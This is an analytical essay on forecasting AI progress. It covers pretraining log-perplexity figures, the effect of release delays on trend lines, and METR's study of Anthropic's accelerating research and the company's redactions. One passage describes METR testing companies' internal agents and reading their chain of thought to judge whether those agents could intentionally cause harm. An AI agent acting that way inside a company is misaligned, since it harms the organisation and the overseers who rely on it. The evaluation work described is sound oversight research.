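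Many people took GPT-5 as proof that scaling was dead. That could mean that larger pretraining runs no longer improved predictions, that better predictions no longer made models much more useful, or only that companies had paused making runs larger. A low compute estimate for GPT-5 is direct evidence only that OpenAI hadn't made its run larger. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, insisted that pretraining wasn't dead and that companies were using up the cheaper gains from reasoning first. Epoch's researchers expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, though Josh You didn't expect a run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

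People had the same argument a year earlier, with even less evidence. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts how Bloomberg and The Information reported in late 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with recent large runs. Anthropic had promised a model called Claude 3.5 Opus, then removed its release date from the company's website. SemiAnalysis disagreed, reporting that Anthropic had finished the model, found that it performed as well as expected for its size, and kept it to help train a smaller one. Outsiders couldn't tell which account was right because Anthropic didn't publish the model's prediction error at the end of pretraining, which would have settled the matter.

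### A rough estimate for 2026

There seem to be no published compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra. But Microsoft has said enough to allow a rough estimate for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Exame reports that Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips in 38 days. Each chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so at the utilization reported for GPT-4, the run would have used about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, twice as much as GPT-4. On the day Microsoft announced the model, its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told employees that Microsoft had a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had trained it with a quarter of the compute. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute* relays his remarks from Business Insider. If he meant MAI-Base-2, his comparison implies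 that OpenAI used about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP for Sol's base model, about eight times as much as for GPT-4.

This is much less reliable than the GPT-4 figure. Chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so if Microsoft trained in that format, both estimates could double. The comparison with OpenAI comes from a second-hand report of a speech in which Suleyman was praising his own team. However, Microsoft is OpenAI's partner and investor, and he said he was using technical information Microsoft had about OpenAI's models. Even the doubled figure, 3.6 × 10^26, is well short of 10^27, which fits You's expectation that a run of that size would not be possible until 2027.

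An eightfold increase in compute over more than three years is slower than the old trend, which would have multiplied it by at least 64 in three years. If the estimate is even roughly right, either pretraining contributed little to recent progress or OpenAI had become much better at it. Knowing the compute isn't enough to tell which, but a measure of how well each base model predicts text would help.

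### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

OpenAI published such a measure on 22 November 2026, in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI has tracked the log-perplexity of its pretrained models for years, and the post plots it from GPT-3.5 onward. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that companies usually guard such data as a trade secret. Pachocki wrote that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

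Log-perplexity is a model's average prediction error per token on text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The measure looks only at the probability p it gave to the token that actually came next, and averages over all n tokens:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i, given all earlier tokens)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would score zero, and one that always gave it 50% would score 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Perplexity is e^L, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. The table's last two numerical columns convert the log-perplexity, assuming, as is usual, that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

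| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Unnamed later model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | New capabilities, not specified |

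The gain from 37% to 47% compounds over a long text. For a passage of 100 tokens, the 0.76 model gives the actual text a probability about ten billion times higher than GPT-3.5 does. To predict text that well, a model has to learn much of what the author knew, which is why Pachocki treats the number as a measure of general intelligence.

The shape of the curve surprised people more than the individual values did. In thezvi's reading of the plot, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 was the exception, and thezvi attributes its better score to its size. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 in early 2026 and then became very steep, with a large drop by GPT-6.2 and another to a model that OpenAI was still using only internally.

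OpenAI's models became far more capable during the flat years, and GPT-5.2's time horizon was nearly ninety times as long as GPT-4's. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration in 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation, although AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the newest models. That differs somewhat from METR's finding that more compute did not cause the speedup at Anthropic. The two companies may have improved for different reasons. But OpenAI doesn't say how much of its gain came from research and how much from compute, so the two accounts might also be more similar than they seem.

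Pachocki connects the fall in log-perplexity to a sudden improvement in the models' mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and when it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, solutions started to appear one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. thezvi accepts this account but doubts that it shows causation. Almost everything about OpenAI's models was improving at the same time, including their post-training, so the improvement in mathematics would have coincided with a lower log-perplexity whether or not one caused the other.

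### How Microsoft and others responded

Microsoft was the only other company known to have published a comparable figure in the days that followed. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Suleyman gave 0.819 for a model he called MAI-2 Base, presumably the one announced in October. The number can be compared directly with OpenAI's because Microsoft had permission to use OpenAI's test set and the two companies' models divide text into tokens in the same way. Suleyman described the result as "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which would put Sol's base model at roughly 0.82, about halfway between GPT-4 and the model that solved the mathematics problems. He had claimed more five weeks earlier, when he told his employees that Microsoft's model was stronger.

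Microsoft's result is useful evidence that the scale isn't peculiar to OpenAI's models, because a separate team with its own data got close to the same score on the same test set and the same tokens. It isn't evidence about whether GPT-4's score from 2023 is comparable with the later ones, which is what most of the doubts are about.

Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Several people who usually press AI companies for more openness also welcomed it, including Ajeya Cotra of METR and Daniel Kokotajlo, who said that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi also quotes, strongly suspects that METR saw equivalent numbers for Anthropic's models and had to redact them, though he has no inside information. Anthropic may also be silent for legal reasons. It had recently gone public, and the restrictions on what it could say afterwards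 ran until 14 December.

Pachocki wants companies to control the pace of development by agreeing on limits, defined partly by log-perplexity, that none would cross until methods for understanding and monitoring AI had reached a stated milestone. PYMNTS points out that he gave neither a first limit nor a date. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, wasn't sure log-perplexity was the right choice but thought it much better than training compute, because a limit on compute wouldn't account for gains in efficiency. If a developer can match a leading open model with a fiftieth of the operations, as Magic claims, a cap on operations won't hold it back for long.

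### How far to trust the curve

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible. The most obvious possible cause is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It isn't clear whether the plot corrects for that change.

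Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how much text each token covers. If a new tokenizer uses 10% fewer tokens for the same code, each token covers more code and is harder to predict. A model exactly as good as GPT-4 would then score 0.91 / 0.9, or 1.01, instead of 0.91. That apparent decline in quality is larger than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. An uncorrected change of tokenizer could therefore have hidden real progress during the flat stretch in 2024.

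Suleyman suggests bits per byte for comparisons between companies, which avoids the problem by spreading the error over the length of the text:

bits per byte = L × (number of tokens / number of bytes) / ln 2

OpenAI could recalculate its whole series this way without revealing anything about how it trains models. The steep fall in 2026 is harder to attribute to the tokenizer, unless OpenAI changed it again. Suleyman's statement that Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI does not suggest that it did.

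There are also doubts about the test set, which Hindustan Times describes as a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training. According to thezvi, OpenAI admits the set is small. That makes each score noisier, but noise would more likely scatter the points than produce three flat years and a sudden drop. The use of code is probably a bigger problem than the set's size. Companies now train models to program well, and a model that had seen much more code would predict OpenAI's code better without necessarily knowing more about law or biology. OpenAI recognises the problem for the older models in the series, saying that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what they were trained on.

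At least OpenAI didn't choose the test set specially. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI used error on its internal code as a core metric for that model, partly because public benchmarks had leaked into training data. But if researchers repeatedly keep whichever method does best on the same small set of code, they will sometimes select methods that suit that code but are no better in general.

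A model with a low score predicts well but may still be inaccurate. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers warn that a model can learn to predict false statements as well as true ones.

Then there is the floor. Some of what a programmer types next is arbitrary, such as the name of a variable, and no model could predict it with certainty. OpenAI doesn't know how much of the remaining error is of this kind. The answer has a large effect on how far away the 0.68 to 0.70 range is. Researchers usually describe the relation between error and compute with a formula like this one:

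L = E + A × C^(−a)

E is the floor, C is effective compute, and A and a are constants. DeepMind's 2022 study of how to balance model size against data implied a value of about 0.15 for a on general text. If OpenAI's code behaves similarly, the compute needed for each step depends on the floor as follows.

| Assumed floor | Effective compute to go from 0.91 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
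| 0.50 | 21 times more | 8 times more |
| 0.60 | 82 times more | 46 times more |
| 0.65 | About 310 times more | About 850 times more |

If the floor is low, the next step is smaller than the one OpenAI has just taken and could come soon, but if it is high, the next step is harder and might take years, unless new algorithms change the formula. The two cases would look much the same on the plot today. Pachocki expects progress to appear to slow as models approach the floor, but he expects small gains there to correspond to larger leaps in ability. He may be right, but it would then be hard to tell from the curve alone whether progress was slowing or speeding up.

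### What the figures change for forecasters

Outsiders who studied compute in 2025 inferred that GPT-5 owed its abilities mainly to post-training, and the flat curve supports that inference. Some people went further and declared pretraining finished, which later progress contradicts. GPT-5.3 came out about six months after GPT-5, and by late 2026 pretraining was improving faster than at any time since GPT-3.5.

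GPT-4.5 has similar log-perplexity to GPT-5.5, according to thezvi, so the large run produced a base model about as good at prediction as one OpenAI released more than a year later. It lacked the post-training to make that ability useful at a price customers would pay. You told Transformer that OpenAI probably considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. Many outsiders instead took its reception as a sign that larger runs had stopped working.

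For the same reason, OpenAI may have improved its pretraining during the three years when the plot is flat. The company was releasing models that were cheaper to run. If GPT-5's base model matched GPT-4's predictions with a fraction of the operations, that was a large improvement in algorithms, and it would appear on the plot as a horizontal line. The training compute for each point would show whether this happened, but OpenAI left those figures out, so forecasters still don't have the split between compute and algorithms, which they most wanted.

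The figures affect how much weight a forecaster should put on the trend in time horizons. Until the end of 2025, that trend apparently depended on post-training alone, at least at OpenAI, and a forecaster could reasonably have expected it to slow once the easy gains were gone. Pretraining has since started to contribute again, which makes a slowdown in the next year or so less likely. The trend does not yet clearly show a steeper rise from combining the two, since the doubling time reported in November was no shorter than METR's fastest estimate from January, although the tasks differed.

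Extrapolating the curve gives a rough date, probably in 2027, for log-perplexity to reach the 0.68–0.70 range. Starting from GPT-5.2, which was roughly at GPT-4's level, log-perplexity fell by about 0.15 in about a year. At that rate, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to that range in five or six months, and the unnamed internal model may already be part of the way there.

Turning that into a date for AGI would require knowing which log-perplexity AGI corresponds to, and nobody does. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* had made the same complaint about earlier graphs of this kind. The lines were straight, but he couldn't say at what perplexity a model would be able to reorganise a large program on its own. The new figures show a few such thresholds, but only after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, observed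 that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Pachocki agrees that it wasn't clear in advance, and he writes of the abilities he expects at 0.68 to 0.70, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

AGI may not correspond to a fixed level of log-perplexity. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same log-perplexity, yet GPT-5.2 can often do tasks that take a person an hour, which GPT-4 can't. If post-training can make that much difference, AGI could arrive at a log-perplexity of 0.70 with one post-training method and not arrive even at 0.60 with another.

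## Unreleased models and the trend outsiders can see

The last model on OpenAI's log-perplexity plot was available only to the company's staff. METR's chart of time horizons includes no such model. METR plots each model at its release date, and the November measurements by Kinniment and colleagues also cover public models. A forecaster who extends such a chart is projecting from a record of releases, and the companies choose their timing. If they start waiting longer to release models, progress will look slower than it is.

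### How a delay distorts a trend line

Suppose that the time horizon of a company's best model doubles every d months, and that the company releases each model L months after finishing it. The best public model is then the one that was the company's best L months ago:

public horizon = internal horizon / 2^(L/d)

If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, and a company releases each model six months after developing it, the company's best internal model can do tasks about 2.8 (2^1.5) times as long as its best public model can. When the public model can do 16-hour tasks, the company already has one that can do 45-hour tasks.

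As long as the delay stays at six months, the public curve is the internal one shifted six months later, so outsiders still infer the correct doubling time. If they correctly project that a public model will reach some threshold in June 2029, the company will have had such a model since December 2028. Their date is correct under FRI's definition of AGI, which requires a commercial product, but six months late under a definition like HLMI, which depends only on what machines can do. A six-month error matters a good deal if AGI is expected in 2027, but hardly at all if it is expected in 2047.

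A growing delay also lowers the slope of the trend outsiders see. Suppose the company's horizon doubles every four months, and the delay lengthens from two months to six over a year. At the start of the year, outsiders see what the company had two months earlier, and at the end they see what it had six months earlier. The company developed those two models only eight months apart, so outsiders count two doublings in the year instead of three and infer a doubling time of six months.

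| Delay at start of year | Delay at end of year | Internal progress that becomes visible | Doublings seen | Inferred doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 12 months | 3 | 4 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | 8 months | 2 | 6 months |
| 6 months | 2 months | 16 months | 4 | 3 months |

If the delay lengthens by g months every month, outsiders will infer a doubling time of d / (1 − g), where d is the true doubling time. In the table's middle row, g is one third. The bottom row shows the opposite error, in which a company appears to have sped up when it has only started releasing its models sooner.

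Over a long projection, using the wrong doubling time causes more error than not seeing the unreleased models. At the end of the middle row, the public horizon is 16 hours. Tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours are seven doublings away, so an outsider who uses the six-month figure expects AI to be able to do them in 42 months. Inside the company, the horizon is already 45 hours and doubles every four months, so it reaches 2,000 hours in 22 months. Of the 20-month difference, six months come from the delay and 14 from the wrong doubling time.

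If the delay kept growing at the same rate, the outsider would correctly predict when the system was released to the public, but the company would by then have had it for 20 months. A company with competitors is unlikely to hold back a product for that long. Once the delay stopped growing, the public curve would steepen to match the actual rate of progress, and outsiders would mistake this for a sudden acceleration.

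Companies seldom publish when they finished a model, so outsiders can rarely work out the delay L, let alone whether it is growing. If it had grown by one month over the year before the November report, outsiders could easily have missed the change, and the reported doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 3.3 months.

AI companies have access to their models before customers do, and Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by thezvi, points out that they also run them with far more computation than anyone outside does. His figure of 10,000 times is loose, but if he is broadly right, a model can do more for its developer than for the public even after its release. Correcting for the delay before release would not account for that difference.

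### What METR found at Anthropic

Correcting a trend for the delay before release requires the scores of unreleased models and the dates when staff began to use them. Anthropic gave METR both. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for internal models, measures of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic turned down a small number of requests. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR worked from the company's records and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

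Most of the team came to believe that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. This estimate is a judgement based partly on evidence that readers cannot see.

METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes almost as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's graph, puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 for the old one.

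METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training runs may well have kept growing and contributed as much to each year's progress as before, but they did not start growing faster when the models started improving faster.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that AI had led them to try far more. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. So far AI has mostly assisted human researchers, and the staff mentioned only "signs of life" of important work that AI does entirely alone.

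The result carries some extra weight because, according to thezvi, METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces METR's initial reasoning in German. METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising because research usually brings diminishing returns and depends on growing compute, so some other input would have had to increase remarkably.

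### From 1.7 to 1.9

Anthropic had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document that accompanies a release. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its own figure differs because it included data from models that had not yet been released.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Anthropic's unreleased models under the codenames that the company gave METR. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. These models have no release dates to plot on a chart, but METR knew when each became available to most of Anthropic's employees.

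The change in the number is small. At 1.7 times the old rate, the past year brought about 20 months of progress at the earlier pace, and at 1.9 times it brought about 23. The published figure is also well inside METR's interval. Anyone who read the Haiku document could have learned of an acceleration nearly as large, so Wildeford's claim that the acceleration is visible only when one counts the internal models goes too far.

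The unreleased models did more than the public ones to show whether Anthropic's progress had sped up or had only jumped once. Mythos, the family that Anthropic introduced in 2026, scored well above its predecessors, and thezvi concedes that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. Suppose the old rate is 15 points a year. If it rises to 29, Anthropic is 7 points ahead of its old trend after six months, the same lead that a single 7-point jump at that moment would give it. Six months later, the faster rate has produced a lead of 14 points, while the lead from the jump is still 7. Distinguishing the two therefore takes later models, and the latest models were unreleased.

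Their scores kept pulling away from the old trend, which counts against a single jump but doesn't rule out a jump combined with faster growth. dprkay finds that a substantial jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits the points quite well. This comes from one person redrawing a graph with Claude's help, and there are few points. Still, the difference between a jump and faster growth matters to forecasters. A one-time jump of 7 points brings every later milestone forward by about five and a half months, while a faster rate brings milestones forward by more the further off they are.

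The same graph shows roughly how far unreleased models were ahead of public ones. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models, and dprkay puts the gaps at 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the current pace. Model 4 was probably further ahead. A model that finished training at the start of September and was still unreleased at the end of October had been hidden for two months. Anthropic's trend rises by nearly five points in that time, which is about one doubling of the 80% time horizon by the rule of thumb that five points double it. These are rough figures for one company in one month, but they suggest that outsiders were behind by weeks or a couple of months, much less than the half-year in the worked example.

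These unreleased models can't have caused most of the acceleration, which The Indian Express also attributes to them. The acceleration began in October 2025, nine months before the earliest of the three finished training. Any help from AI in those nine months came from older models, many of which the public could also use.

### How far to trust the estimate

METR's confidence interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include or how to fit them. Brinsa reports that when METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, which is outside the original interval. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for that difference,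 that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Another limitation is that AECI combines results on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI companies can train heavily on such tasks. If five points were worth one doubling of the 80% horizon, a gain of 29 points a year would mean a doubling roughly every two months. METR's measurements of public models put the doubling time at 3.6 months. The two figures don't necessarily contradict each other, because they cover different sets of models and AECI may not share Epoch's scale. But given the tasks AECI measures, forecasters probably shouldn't use the faster figure directly to predict AGI.

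The baseline may also be too low. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like acceleration. If the normal rate were 20% higher than the measured one, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. But dprkay reads the old rate as about 15 points a year, close to Epoch AI's figure for the best models across the industry. If the two indices are comparable, Anthropic's earlier progress wasn't slow compared with its competitors'.

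Staff polls give a far more dramatic picture. In informal votes on Slack, the company's messaging system, employees estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats this as very weak evidence. People answered with an emoji and little thought, and in any case a person's speed at their own work is different from the speed at which a company improves its models. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest alone, such as waiting for a training run, the whole would go only about twice as fast:

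1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2

So the polls and the main estimate can both be right, but the polls do little to confirm it.

The estimate may also be too low. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, and its index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models had become in practice. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 seems to summarize this evidence more fairly than the 1.9 that most headlines rounded to two.

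### What Anthropic removed

Most readers have to take much of this on trust. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version. METR writes that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material, which they did.

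The redactions mainly cover the explanation for the trend. Readers can see AECI scores for the unreleased models, which was enough for dprkay to redraw the graph and test another explanation of it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's table of what it saw but could not describe includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Without these, outsiders can't check the 80% attributed to AI or METR's tentative finding that nothing obvious will stop progress in the next 12 months. That finding matters more to a long-range forecast than the size of last year's acceleration.

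Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and would give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. METR's study began before Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and is separate from that commitment.

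His argument is persuasive for research methods, since a competitor could copy them. It is weaker for a growth rate or a forecast, which reveals how fast Anthropic is progressing but not its methods. Still, a rival might infer from even a growth rate which line of research is working, and outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic chose sensibly what to withhold. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had an ordinary commercial reason for secrecy as well as the safety one.

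Full publication would have let outsiders examine the evidence and disagree, but it might not have settled the matter either. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to fit it together.

METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion.

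### The public and private risk reports

In August, before METR's study, Anthropic wrote in its Risk Report that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) noted at the time that Anthropic was less confident in this than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, that version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's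 conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's sentence may still have been literally true. It compares research with AI to research without it, whereas METR's headline figure compares Anthropic's current rate of progress with its rate before October 2025. Suppose that rate has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the company would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate, so AI speeds it up by a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. That is below 2, even though progress is twice as fast as before. In that case, a forecaster who took "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that the trend had barely changed would have been badly wrong.

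METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also considers it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who read her METR colleagues' study, went further in November, writing that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed.

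In May, before it criticised the August report, METR (2026) concluded that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and thought the argument missed ways AI could substantially accelerate research.

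The numbers Anthropic released over the autumn were closer to METR's estimate. thezvi recalls that the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, published about six weeks before METR's study, put the speedup at 1.5 or more. The Haiku figure of 1.7 followed, and then METR's 1.9. Someone who read the system cards closely would have learned less about the pace from METR than someone who relied on the August report, though they would have had only Anthropic's word for the earlier figures.

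### Testing models before release

Evaluators can also measure the gap between internal and public models directly by giving both the same tests. METR got some of the access this requires for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the agents they used internally from 16 February to 16 March. According to METR's announcement, reposted in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models and read their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

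METR's study examined whether agents inside a company could intentionally cause harm, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. Although the study was not about the speed of progress, the same arrangement could also help forecasters. One comparison of internal and public models would give the delay L at a single moment, and a second a year later would show whether L was growing and so distorting the slope. The comparisons would have to cover several companies, because the best public model and the best hidden one may come from different developers.

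Readers had to take less on trust in the pilot than in the Anthropic study. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. METR says that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This may be because assessing whether an agent could misbehave reveals fewer trade secrets than explaining why a company's research is speeding up.

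Outsiders can also learn about models they can't use by checking the models' mathematical proofs, which doesn't require access to the models themselves. The clearest case is the ten open problems that OpenAI announced Astra had solved before its release, although a formal proof can be valid without establishing the result claimed for it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude has passed technical checks, but it is a less clear measure of what AI can do alone because Alpöge is a professional mathematician.

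A correct proof sets a minimum for what a model can do but doesn't give its success rate. An announcement of ten solutions would look the same whether Astra had attempted a dozen problems or a thousand. Ten from a dozen would suggest that research mathematics was close to routine for Astra, while ten from a thousand would suggest that it sometimes got lucky. Estimating a time horizon requires the failures as well as the successes, so results like these can't put an unreleased model on METR's chart.

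### When the hidden model is no better

The analysis so far assumes that unreleased models are stronger than public ones. The delay formula also assumes this, because it treats every unreleased model as one that will be released, but some never are. METR's data from Anthropic include a model labelled only "Unreleased 2022", which was four years old by the time of the study and no use as a guide to the frontier.

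A company might withhold a model because it is dangerous, unfinished or disappointing, or because it costs too much to run for the improvement it brings. These reasons are hard for outsiders to tell apart, because they see only that the model wasn't released. Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic announced but never released, is an example. Press reports suggested that it had disappointed, which would mean that the best public models in 2024 were about as good as Anthropic's best. SemiAnalysis reported that it had performed as expected, which would mean that Anthropic had a better model in private.

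A forecaster can allow for this by discounting the lead. Suppose a company finished a model three months ago and hasn't released it, and there is a one-in-three chance that it is no better than the public one. The expected lead is then two months of progress, not three. If the horizon doubles every four months, the best guess for the internal horizon is about 1.4 times the public one instead of 1.7. The one-in-three chance is invented, but people who assume that the laboratories must have something far better are setting it to zero, which is also a guess and a less plausible one.

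Companies' choices about what to announce bias outsiders' view in the same direction. They have good reason to publicise an unreleased model that solves a famous problem and little reason to mention one that failed to improve on its predecessor, so the news that reaches outsiders is better than the average result inside. METR's study is less affected because its staff asked for data and could report refusals, though Anthropic still decided what to hand over.

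Evidence from inside the labs can also support a later forecast. Naam bases his case for slower progress on internal data from OpenAI and Google, and largely leaves out Anthropic because it has not released data of comparable detail. METR's study shows that Anthropic's models are improving faster on well-specified tasks, but this doesn't refute Naam, who argues that such tasks are a poor guide to other work. Anthropic could show whether the acceleration extends to messier work by publishing success rates for real assignments of different lengths, as OpenAI did, without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

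## How AI-assisted research changes the expected date

METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. An acceleration caused by AI is harder to extrapolate than one caused by hiring or a single discovery. A one-off speed-up shortens the wait for AGI by a fixed factor. For example, doubling the pace would cut a six-year wait to three years, if the pace then held steady. But when AI speeds up research, that research produces better AI, which can speed up research again, so the pace may not stay at double.

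The table compares a forecaster who thinks AGI is six years away at the old pace with one who thinks it is 24 years away, roughly the position of FRI's median expert. In the last two rows, research starts at twice the old pace, so the first year's worth of progress takes six months. Each further year's worth takes 10% or 20% less time than the one before.

| Pace of research | Six years of progress | 24 years of progress |
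|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6 years | 24 years |
| Constant doubled pace | 3 years | 12 years |
| Doubled, then 10% less time per step | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| Doubled, then 20% less time per step | 1.8 years | 2.5 years |

Feedback brings the first forecaster's date forward by at most 14 months, and the second's by seven to ten years, compared with a constant doubled pace. Anyone who accepts METR's estimate and still expects AGI in the late 2040s has to believe either that the acceleration won't last or that it is mostly in skills that were never the main obstacle. The latter is easy to defend, because METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

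### From one person's work to the whole company's

A twelvefold gain for Anthropic's staff is compatible with a doubled pace for the company, because AI speeds up only part of the work. If it speeds up a share f of the work by a factor k, then:

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI makes 55% of the work (f = 0.55) 12 times as fast (k = 12), the company as a whole works about twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, the company would be only 2.2 times as fast, because the other 45% would take as long as before. When the staff's estimate of k doubled from about 6 to 12, the overall speedup in this example rose only from 1.85 to 2.0. For the company to work four times as fast, AI would have to speed up 82% of the work twelvefold.

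"Four times as productive" can mean several things. Anthropic reported a figure of that size for Claude Mythos Preview, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a demanding interpretation, in which Anthropic would value its AI and the following alternative equally: technical employees who, without AI, got four hours of work done in every hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking. According to the essay, a gain of that kind is very unlikely, and anyone who believed in it should expect AGI much sooner.

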